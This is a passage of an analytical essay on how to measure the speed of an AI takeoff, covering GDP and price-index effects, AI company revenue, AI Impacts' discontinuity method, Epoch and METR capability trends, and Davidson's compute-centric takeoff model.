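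Wentworth concludes that GDP growth measured at recent prices mostly reflects the goods that technology has improved least, because a good whose price collapses counts for almost nothing in the total. He uses this to explain why American output has grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though computing has become vastly cheaper. Some things would stay expensive even after a huge leap in AI, and he expects these to dominate GDP and keep its growth smooth.

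The same effect hides the difference between a large improvement and an enormous one. Suppose two goods each account for half of all spending, and one becomes either 10 or 10,000 times cheaper while the price of the other stays the same. In either case, people still divide their money equally between the two, so they buy 10 or 10,000 times as much of the cheaper good.

| Prices used to value output | Growth if one good becomes 10 times cheaper | Growth if it becomes 10,000 times cheaper |
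|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 5.5-fold | 5,000-fold |
| New prices | 1.82-fold | 2.00-fold |
| Chained index | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |

At the new prices, an improvement a thousand times greater raises measured growth by only a tenth. Output never quite doubles, no matter how cheap the first good becomes, because the other half of the original basket still costs the same.

Official statistics largely avoid this result. In the discussion of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, one reader pointed out that chained indices, which in effect use every year as a base year, are now the standard method for real GDP. The United States adopted them in 1996, and nearly all rich countries have too. The US index takes the geometric mean of growth at old and new prices, which is 2.02 in the apples and brass example. In the table, a chained index easily separates the two improvements.

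It does so only because people in this example keep spending half their money on the good that has become cheap. If they instead wanted the two goods in fixed proportions, such as one software service for every house, both quantities would rise together, by 1.82-fold or 2.00-fold, and every index would show the same growth. The price objection is therefore strongest when people soon have enough of whatever AI makes cheap. In a chained index, a good that accounts for 1.5 per cent of spending adds only 1.5 percentage points to growth when its production doubles every year.

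Another reader argued that a measure of output should behave this way, because a good no longer matters much if a ten-thousandfold fall in its price hardly changes what people can do. The average transistor, for example, does less important work now than in 1960. Real GDP is also fairly reliable over short intervals, when prices have little time to change. Christiano's criterion uses intervals of one and four years, which would normally be short enough, but relative prices could change more in a year of takeoff than they have in past decades. Anyone who writes a forecast question that names a data source for world output should therefore also state how the statisticians update its prices.

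### Investment that takes time to pay off

New technology can even lower measured productivity at first, as Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out in their textbook *The Economics of Growth*. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all raised output in the long run, but businesses first had to reorganise at considerable cost to use them well.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017). Much of the investment that AI requires is intangible, such as new procedures, staff training and data, and national accounts leave most of it out. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns 10 of them for a year to redesign its work around AI. Only the other 90 produce goods that statisticians can count, so measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent, although the firm has built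 something valuable. When the redesign later raises output, measured productivity growth is overstated because the statistics never recorded the investment.

This effect can hide the start of an acceleration but could hardly hide a whole four-year doubling. If the economy's real capacity grew by 19 per cent a year, enough to double in four years, while measured output grew by 3 per cent, uncounted investment would have to absorb 13 per cent of capacity in the first year and 44 per cent in the fourth. Much AI spending also goes into chips and buildings, which national accounts count as output as soon as they are made.

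Adoption lags distort GDP as a measure of takeoff more when they shrink over time. If every new system took five years to spread through the economy, output would follow capability five years late, and the doublings would come in the same order. But suppose a moderately useful system from 2030 takes five years to spread, a better one from 2032 takes three, and a very powerful one from 2034 takes one. All three would reach the economy in 2035, so four years of AI progress would show up as a one-year jump in output.

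Christiano anticipated part of this problem in his original essay. He argued that present AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so systems in between will take an intermediate time. The system from 2032 does take an intermediate time, but it still reaches the economy at the same time as the others. Whether the systems arrive together depends on how quickly the delay shrinks. If it fell only from five years to three between 2030 and 2034, the first and last systems would reach the economy two years apart.

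He had a better answer when he later discussed the essay against GDP with Kokotajlo. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. If delays are short from the beginning, they have little room to shrink. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind.

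### AI's share of the economy

Critics of GDP as a measure of takeoff still need another measure. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, describes people who refuse to count ChatGPT as evidence for slow takeoff because they always expected governments to stop such systems from transforming housing or medicine. The post suggests that a world with very capable AI tools deserves a name even if the tools make few people rich. One commenter asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, since total output did not.

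Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, proposes measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from 10 to 90 per cent of world economic activity. He excludes ordinary software because the systems must make their own decisions, but he includes work that people could never have done profitably. If AI could do a great deal of work but nobody deployed it, he would count the share of the economy that it could take over. He also suggests comparing the time from 10 to 50 per cent with the time from 50 to 90. These are equal on a logistic curve, so a shorter second stage would show that AI's share was growing faster than such a curve allows.

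Baumann would measure the interval in physical, economic or political time. Physical time is ordinary clock time. In economic time, one year corresponds to about 3.5 per cent growth, so a takeoff during which output quadrupled would last about 40 economic years, however long it took in physical time. Political time measures changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values in the same way, so ten political years contain ten times as much change as an average year does now. He thought a takeoff might well be quick in physical time but much slower in economic and political time.

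Economic time cannot separate slow from fast takeoffs when AI output simply adds to human output, as in the substitution model. If human output stays constant while AI's share rises from 10 to 90 per cent, total output grows ninefold. That is 3.2 doublings, or about 63 economic years, whether the rise takes four decades or four days. Economic time would be more informative if AI mostly replaced human work, because total output would then grow less than ninefold.

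The larger difficulty is that no statistical agency publishes AI's share. A hospital's output depends on doctors, buildings and software together, and any division between them is partly arbitrary. Baumann thought people could still make the division reasonably well by intuition, which may be enough for discussion but would not settle a bet. Someone does count the revenue of AI companies, although it is a cruder measure.

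### Revenue so far and how far it has to grow

In what appears to be his reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano says AI revenue before transformative AI is probably "the biggest question". In 2023 he guessed that this revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. He thought slow takeoff by the output-doubling criterion was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions before AI became transformative. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought whether takeoff met the criterion would depend strongly on how people valued speculative investments in AI.

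World output is roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, so AI revenue of $10 trillion would equal about 8 per cent of it and $30 trillion about 25 per cent, both well short of a doubling. The reasoning behind the first half is presumably that AI earning so much would be worth far more to its users than they paid for it, and that growth would have had time to build up before the first one-year doubling. Investment matters in the second case because output could rise well before sales did, depending on how AI research is valued.

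The latest figures are unaudited annualised run rates, which scale up a short recent period to a full year. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the report. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) cited a single unnamed source for Anthropic's run rate at the end of July. The OpenAI figure deserves particular caution because *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) had put the company's run rate at just over $40 billion. A rise of 75 per cent in under seven weeks would be remarkable even for OpenAI, so the two figures may measure different things.

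Together the two companies would be earning about $135 billion a year, or 0.11 per cent of world output. With the lower figure for OpenAI, the total is $105 billion, or 0.09 per cent. Neither total covers the whole industry, because other companies also sell AI.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Years from $135 billion to $10 trillion | Date reached, counting from October 2026 | Years if the starting point is $105 billion |
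|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.2 | end of 2032 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 3.9 | autumn 2030 | 4.1 |
| 4-fold | 3.1 | late 2029 | 3.3 |

Uncertainty about OpenAI's revenue changes these dates by less than five months, while the assumed growth rate changes them by up to three years. OpenAI's recent growth has been near the top of the assumed range. Its finance chief said that its revenue run rate more than tripled, from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026).

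It would be much harder for AI revenue to keep tripling every year. Starting from $135 billion, it would rise by $270 billion in the first year, about 0.2 per cent of present world output, and by $7.3 trillion in the fourth, about 6 per cent. Customers would have to fund these increases by cutting other spending or by producing more. If revenue tripled for two years and then doubled each year, it would reach $10 trillion in about five years instead of four.

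The 2023 comment leaves out the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, which revenue would take a little over three years to cross if it doubled each year and about two if it tripled. Forecasters who use this criterion would need to say how they would interpret a transformation that began in that range. They would also need to define "transformative AI" without reference to growth, or the test would be partly circular.

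### Revenue, value added and benefit

A company's revenue differs from its contribution to GDP, which is its value added, or what it sells minus what it buys from other companies. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of subscriptions and pays a cloud provider $60 for computing, and the cloud provider pays a power company $20 for electricity. The three companies' revenues total $180, but their value added totals only $100 if the power company buys nothing from others. Adding the revenue of AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers would count the same dollars several times.

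AI revenue can also diverge from total output when businesses buy AI. If a software firm pays $100 for AI instead of paying a contractor $100, and sells the same product at the same price, AI revenue rises by $100 but total output doesn't change. Output rises only when the contractor finds other productive work. AI revenue can therefore rise as AI takes over tasks before, or even without, any increase in output, which makes it a better guide to Baumann's share than to Christiano's doublings.

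Revenue also differs from the benefit to users. Yudkowsky raised this in the exchange with Christiano, when they considered using income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, as a test. If several companies compete, each may earn far less than its product is worth to customers, and its earnings may hardly change as the technology improves. For example, if a million programmers each pay $20 a month for an assistant that is worth $500 a month to them, the sellers earn $20 million a month and the users gain $480 million. If competition then halves the price, revenue falls to $10 million and the users' gain rises to $490 million.

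A reader of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gave an extreme example of this, a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill were expensive at first and slowly became cheaper, it would greatly raise measured output. If it were very cheap from the first day, it would add little to measured output and might even lower it by destroying much of the existing healthcare industry. A single dose that made people immortal would have no sales once everyone had taken it.

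Low AI revenue is thus weak evidence that AI has little effect. High revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, at least when customers pay with their own earnings rather than money from investors betting on AI.

Kokotajlo considered the market value of leading AI projects a significantly better proxy than world output. Market value can respond to a product long before it earns anything, and it reflects profits that competition has not yet removed. But it also responds to enthusiasm. Yudkowsky observed in 2021 that Tesla and Bitcoin had risen sharply in value without much effect on housing or steel production.

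### AI and growth in 2026

Revenue at least puts an upper limit on how much the two companies can have added to growth directly. Even if all $135 billion were value added, and all of it had appeared within the past year, it would have raised world growth by about 0.11 percentage points. This figure excludes data centre construction and any productivity gains among users, both of which could be larger.

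*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, provides a broader check using twelve indicators that the lab updates monthly. It adapts a list by the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded in 2021 that an "economic singularity", a lasting and rapid rise in growth caused by information technology, was not near. In June 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. Seven indicators were neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (the part of growth that additional labour and capital do not explain). Output growth was close to its historical average. Three indicators gave mild evidence of takeoff, including a slight increase in the growth of electricity generation.

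The two indicators that gave strong evidence were capital's share of income and software and research's share of the stock of business assets. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, hold it flat from its 2010 level, and simulate the range of values that chance alone could produce. A reading above 95 per cent of the simulated values counts as strong evidence. An indicator can pass this test just by continuing to rise as it did before 2019, and the lab says both of these are continuing their historical upward trends. Those trends would be consistent with the early stages of an AI takeoff, but also with economic changes that began long before ChatGPT.

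## Breaks in the trend of capability measures

Economic statistics show the effects of AI late, if at all. Researchers can test a new model within days of its release, so a sudden advance should show up much sooner in measures of what AI systems can do. To call an advance sudden, they need a rule for estimating what would have happened without it.

### Jumps measured in years

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts developed a rule for measuring discontinuities in the history of technology, which they describe in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They pick a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin in a day, and collect its record values over time. For each new record, the size of the discontinuity is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that actually passed.

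Let the trend start at value *x*₀ in year *t*₀, let the last record before the advance be *x*₁ in year *t*₁, and let the new record be *x*₂ in year *t*₂. For a linear trend,

size = (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/*r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁), where *r* = (*x*₁ − *x*₀)/(*t*₁ − *t*₀)

and for an exponential one,

size = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/*g* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁), where *g* = ln(*x*₁/*x*₀)/(*t*₁ − *t*₀)

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric that has been growing by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the researchers had judged the trend to be exponential, with the same two units of growth in its latest year, the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

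Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, catching up does not count. If a metric does not change for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the size of the break is zero. The researchers also leave out a metric's first increase from zero, which would count as infinitely many years of progress.

Much of the rest of the method relies on judgement. The researchers treat trends as linear or exponential unless the data clearly follow another curve, and they lean towards exponential when in doubt. They call a discontinuity substantial if it equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate, large if it equals a hundred, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point plainly departs from it. They also avoid metrics that nobody cares about, since anyone can construct one with a jump in it. Their example is the rate at which a grocery store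 delivered seltzer to Grace's street around the time her household discovered that it was the cheapest.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. They classed 39 as large and judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. The team looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, so this share of about a third is a loose upper limit for technology in general.

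Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest breaks. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Another of the ten breaks was the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic trend was closer to the past growth of the Royal Navy's largest ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general.

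A measure can also jump because of gradual progress that it doesn't capture. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships, so the transatlantic record reflected years of improvement all at once. A measure of AI could jump in the same way if systems improve gradually at several skills but a test gives no credit until they have all of them.

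The investigation includes two cases from AI, and neither has a ten-year discontinuity. One is the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Its jump in 2007, which AI Impacts uses to illustrate its definition, was worth a little over five years of progress. The other is AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The researchers had only two earlier years of results to extrapolate from in that case.

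### Continuous takeoff as a claim about trends

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), the researcher Matthew Barnett defined the opposite of AI Impacts' break in the trend. In a continuous takeoff, he wrote, development is "roughly in line" with past progress, and no single project jumps ahead and builds something much more competent than anything before it.

Barnett's example is a type of image generator called a GAN. In 2014, GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced almost photographic ones. The change took only four years, but he counted it as continuous because each paper made small improvements on the last and used somewhat more computing power. He said high-definition video from a GAN in late 2019 would have surprised him. He thought AI could speed up its own development without breaking the trend, because a slightly weaker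 system would always have come first.

"Roughly in line" has no numerical threshold, and either of Barnett's two conditions can be met without the other. A single project could pull far ahead of its rivals while staying on the long-run trend if those rivals had stalled. A shared discovery could also push every project above the trend at the same time, without giving any of them a lead.

Hanson's growth modes pose a more serious problem. When a faster mode begins, every extrapolation from the old one is wrong, and the error grows each year.

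As a working rule, AI Impacts researchers keep the old trend after one discontinuity, but after two in a row they accept that growth has changed and start a new trend at the third point. Suppose a metric has grown by one unit a year for fifty years and then switches to 20 units a year. The first year at the new rate counts as a 19-year discontinuity and the second as one of about 14 years, because the first has already raised the average. From the third year on, growth of 20 units a year is the trend. Under this rule, a sudden change in the growth rate therefore counts as two discontinuities. If growth speeds up gradually, there may be no discontinuity to record, however fast the metric eventually grows.

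### A jump in level or a change in slope

Suppose progress follows the line *a* + *bt* until some date *T*. Afterwards it follows

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *J* + *c*(*t* − *T*)

where *J* is a jump in level and *c* is a change in slope. If only *J* is positive, the metric moves above its old line and stays the same distance above it. If only *c* is positive, there is no gap on the first day, but the gap keeps growing. AI Impacts' formula is designed to detect *J*. Most of the evidence for a break in recent AI progress concerns *c*.

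The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the record rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Progress became 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch rounds to a 90 per cent acceleration. The 90 per cent confidence intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for that factor and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

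No step in this acceleration came near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. One of the biggest was OpenAI's o1, which raised the record from 136.4 to 142.3 in about three months at the end of 2024. That gain would have taken about eight months at the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, so the discontinuity was about five months. A ten-year discontinuity at that rate would require a single gain of more than 80 points, about twice what the index gained between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Still, by September 2026 the faster slope had put the record about 17 points above the old line, or two years ahead of it. A forecaster who updated the line with every release would hardly have been surprised, even though an extrapolation made in early 2024 would have been badly wrong.

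METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50 per cent. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a doubling time of about 196 days over the full series since 2019, and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the first rate and 17-fold at the second. The full series includes the recent models, so the difference between the earlier and later periods is larger than the difference between these two rates.

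People disagree about when this faster trend began. Epoch AI, using an earlier version of METR's data, found an acceleration of only 40 per cent and dated it to October 2024. The discussion in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* cites a fit that places the start in February or March 2024. The usual explanation for the acceleration is reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The earlier date fits poorly with this explanation, because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024.

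The break in Epoch's ECI trend may fall five months before o1-preview partly because the fit forces the two lines to meet. If progress jumps by *J* and its rate rises by *c* at date *T*, the old and new lines cross earlier, at *T* − *J*/*c*, and a fit that allows no jump will tend to put the break there. Epoch's slopes differ by 7.1 points a year, so a jump of about three points in September 2024, followed by faster growth, would put the crossing five months earlier. Such a jump would not explain why several models that do not reason as o1-preview does also appear to be on METR's faster trend.

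Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four metrics and allows for a jump in the trend. It fits each curve to early data and checks how well it predicts the results of later models, mainly over the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data contain both a jump and a change in slope.

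Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. One was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Curves that fit the past four years about equally well can therefore give very different forecasts for the next four. The fourth metric, which Epoch built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three metrics that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results.

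*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a deeper objection, that an ECI point has no fixed meaning. As with IQ, the statistical model behind the index sets the distance between scores, so a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep the models in the same order but make the acceleration look greater. The essay also suggests that the ECI and METR's time horizons may share a measurement artefact, since developers build models with benchmarks in mind, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems. Time horizons do at least have a natural unit, since an hour of work is an hour at either end of the scale, though it is debatable whether going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten to twenty.

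### GPT-6 Astra on two scales

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Epoch gave it an ECI of 167, about two points above a model released two days earlier. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, that lead is equal to roughly seven weeks of progress. The lead is uncertain because Epoch's estimates for individual models have wide margins of error. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

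Astra's advance looked much more dramatic on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best score was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, according to the revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

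The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the software that presents the test to a model, tracks what has happened so far and carries out the model's actions. The lower score comes from a standard harness that is the same for all developers' models, and the foundation regards it as the like-for-like figure. For the higher score, the foundation used a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing long interactions. The 37-percentage-point difference between the scores is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra on the standard harness.

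AI Impacts' formula needs a trend, and the March and July scores are just enough to define one. The results below treat the scores as four months apart and add an S-shaped logistic curve to the two usual choices of trend.

| Curve through the March and July scores | Astra at 62.7% | Astra at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 13 weeks ahead | 35 weeks ahead |
| Exponential | 3 weeks behind | 1 week behind |
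| Logistic | on trend | 24 weeks ahead |

Depending on the curve used for the trend, the same score can be a quarter of a year early or slightly late. The exponential curve is the default in ambiguous cases, but it makes little sense here because it predicts a score of about 120 per cent by 3 September. It is so steep because the first score was close to zero, where a gain of a few points multiplies the score many times. The logistic curve better suits a scale with a floor and a ceiling, and it predicts Astra's like-for-like score almost exactly from the two earlier scores. That is weak evidence too, since any curve with two free parameters will pass through two points. By AI Impacts' standards, no verdict based on so short a record could be robust.

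In the last column of the table, the trend comes from one harness and the new score from another. The column shows how large a break someone could report without noticing that the harness had changed.

A bounded scale also limits how large a measured jump can be. Even a perfect score would have been only about 35 weeks ahead of the linear trend, so no result on this test could have counted as a ten-year discontinuity, however capable Astra was. Once a model scores close to 100 per cent, the test is saturated and cannot register further progress, so even a large improvement in the next model would look like almost none. The ECI partly avoids this problem because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models outgrow the old ones.

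### Was Claude Mythos Preview off trend?

Saturation also affects METR's tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. A test with few tasks longer than that can show that a model's horizon exceeds 16 hours, but not whether it is 20 hours or 60.

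Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, puts the leading horizon in April, that of Mythos, at roughly 17 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours some two months earlier, so Mythos gained half a doubling. That gain would take about six weeks on the recent trend, in which horizons double every 89 days, and 14 weeks on the long-run trend, in which they double every 196 days. Mythos was therefore about two weeks behind the recent trend and about five weeks ahead of the long-run one. If its real horizon was 48 hours, it gained two doublings and was nearly four months ahead of even the recent trend.

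The uncertainty was large even before models reached the ceiling. Epoch AI lists a METR estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The top of that interval is three and a half doublings above the bottom, or ten months of progress even at the faster rate. In March 2026, METR also corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress. In June it published a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but described the result as not robust. Time horizon estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether Mythos was a break in the trend.

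The argument has continued with benchmark scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone could be read as showing one step up at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He was always sceptical of this reading, and thinks that data on Anthropic's unreleased models now rule it out.

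Those data come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Globaia reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that growth was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and the new one is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

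Unreleased models matter because companies time their releases partly for business reasons. If a company holds back three successive models and then releases only the last, public data will show a single jump even though the company saw three ordinary steps. Three of the models in METR's data finished training between July and October 2026.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not include uncertainty about the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have been behind the leading companies in 2025, in which case some of its later growth was catching up and 1.4 is more accurate. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their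 earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more cautions from METR, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

Outsiders can't resolve these questions from the report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The evidence METR published favours a change in slope at Anthropic over a single jump at Mythos, though the case is weaker for the industry as a whole. It doesn't show whether the slope has risen once or will keep rising. Globaia also describes a possibility, raised by writers at the publication Scheme, that one larger training run produced much of the gain and the underlying speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

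Later results would distinguish a steeper slope from a one-time jump. If the slope is 29 points a year instead of 15, Anthropic's models will move another 3.5 points away from the old line every quarter, whereas after a pure jump the distance would stay the same.

The ECI record has risen again, to 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 in the November edition that Globaia charts. Compared with Astra's 167 about two months earlier, that would be a discontinuity of three to four months. But comparing scores from different editions may create or hide a jump, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scores 122 in this edition but scored 125.8 in the data Epoch used to date the 2024 acceleration. GPT-5 is a safer point of comparison, because Epoch fixes its score at 150 in every edition. In the fifteen months since GPT-5's release, the record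 has risen by 24 points, or 19 a year. Up to Astra, it had risen by 16 a year, so the increase in the rate comes entirely from one release.

### Writing the claim down beforehand

A forecaster who is free to choose the metric, fitting window, functional form and threshold after seeing the results can find a break or a smooth trend in nearly all of these records. Anyone testing whether takeoff is continuous therefore has to make those choices before the results arrive.

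Choosing the metric includes choosing the harness and the edition of any index, and deciding whether unreleased models count. The past trend depends on the time window used to measure it. METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days come from the same table, and either could serve as "the past trend" for a model released in 2026. The functional form matters most on bounded scales and over long forecasts. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, warns that its test for acceleration assumes a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more gradual.

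AI Impacts' thresholds of ten and a hundred years suited a study of ships and bridges, but under them almost any advance in AI would count as continuous. A jump of one year could matter a great deal if the whole takeoff lasted three years. With a threshold of only a few weeks, measurement error would be counted as discontinuities. On the ECI, six months of progress at the recent rate is about eight points, a little more than the full width of the interval for Gemini 3 Pro.

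A claim about jumps might therefore read: "No model released in 2027 will beat the previous ECI record by at least eight points more than the gain expected between the two releases at 15 points a year, using the scores Epoch publishes on 31 January 2028." The rate comes from a straight line fitted to the records since April 2024. Taking every score from one edition keeps recalculations from affecting the comparison, and the January date gives Epoch a few weeks to score the last models of 2027.

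This claim about jumps needs to be paired with one about slope, such as "The ECI record will rise by less than 22 points during 2027", where 22 points is one and a half times the recent annual rate. If six models, two months apart, each raised the record by five points, it would rise by 30 points in the year and the claim about slope would fail. The claim about jumps would still hold, because each model would be only two and a half points above what the old rate predicts.

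## Time elapsed between two capability milestones

Anyone who mainly wants to know how long takeoff lasts can choose two milestones in AI's development and measure the time between them. Bostrom used human-level AI and superintelligence. Later versions tend to start from an earlier milestone, because much of the disruption may happen before AI matches people at everything.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

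Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. Even a plumber has some, such as working out what is wrong and choosing a repair. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by its economic value in 2020:

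weight of a task = what people earned in 2020 while doing it / everything people earned in 2020

If someone spends a quarter of her working hours on email, a quarter of her pay counts towards email's weight. The starting point is therefore AI that can do tasks accounting for a fifth of total pay, spread over parts of many jobs. Labour receives about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output, so Davidson estimates that AI at this point could add about $10 trillion a year.

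The word "readily" means that firms would find it profitable to reorganise their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are enough computers to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson calls the choice of 20 per cent fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

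### Distance divided by speed

Davidson measures the distance between the two milestones in effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) adds up. This gives a simple relation:

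duration = gap in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, so AI that can do every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do a fifth of them. He expects human investment alone to add about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then 0.4 once the largest training run can't use a larger share of the world's AI chips. With an average of 0.5, the takeoff would last 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years, because the fast early phase would cover half of it.

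The relation also means that a perfectly smooth takeoff can be short. Suppose the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴. The gap is about half an order of magnitude, or one year at Davidson's average speed, even if developers spent decades reaching the first figure. A participant in the discussion of Raemon's terms "smooth" and "sharp" gave this example. He was inclined to say "long duration" and "short duration" instead, though he found the phrases clumsy.

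The eight-year figure assumes that nobody uses AI to improve AI. Once AI does a share *a* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *a*). That factor is 1.25 when AI does 20 per cent of the tasks, 2 at 50 per cent and 4 at 75 per cent. AI can also do the tasks it takes over in far greater volume than people did. Davidson's best guess is that this could raise the factor to as much as its cube, or roughly 2, 8 and 64 in those three cases.

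In a simplified calculation, automation shortens the takeoff from eight years to 3.2, making it 2.5 times as fast. The calculation assumes that the automated share rises steadily from 20 to 100 per cent as effective compute crosses the gap, and that the speed of progress rises by the minimum factor, 1/(1 − *a*). Davidson's full simulation, which also covers spending, hardware and shortages of physical equipment, gives about the same ratio. Those extra bottlenecks lengthen the takeoff to about 12 years without automation, and automation cuts it to about five.

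Davidson also ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs that reflected his uncertainty about their values. The median duration fell to about three years, partly because a large gap is impossible in the runs where full automation turns out to be easy. He then adjusted the results by eye, because the model leaves out sudden breakthroughs and most delays in deployment.

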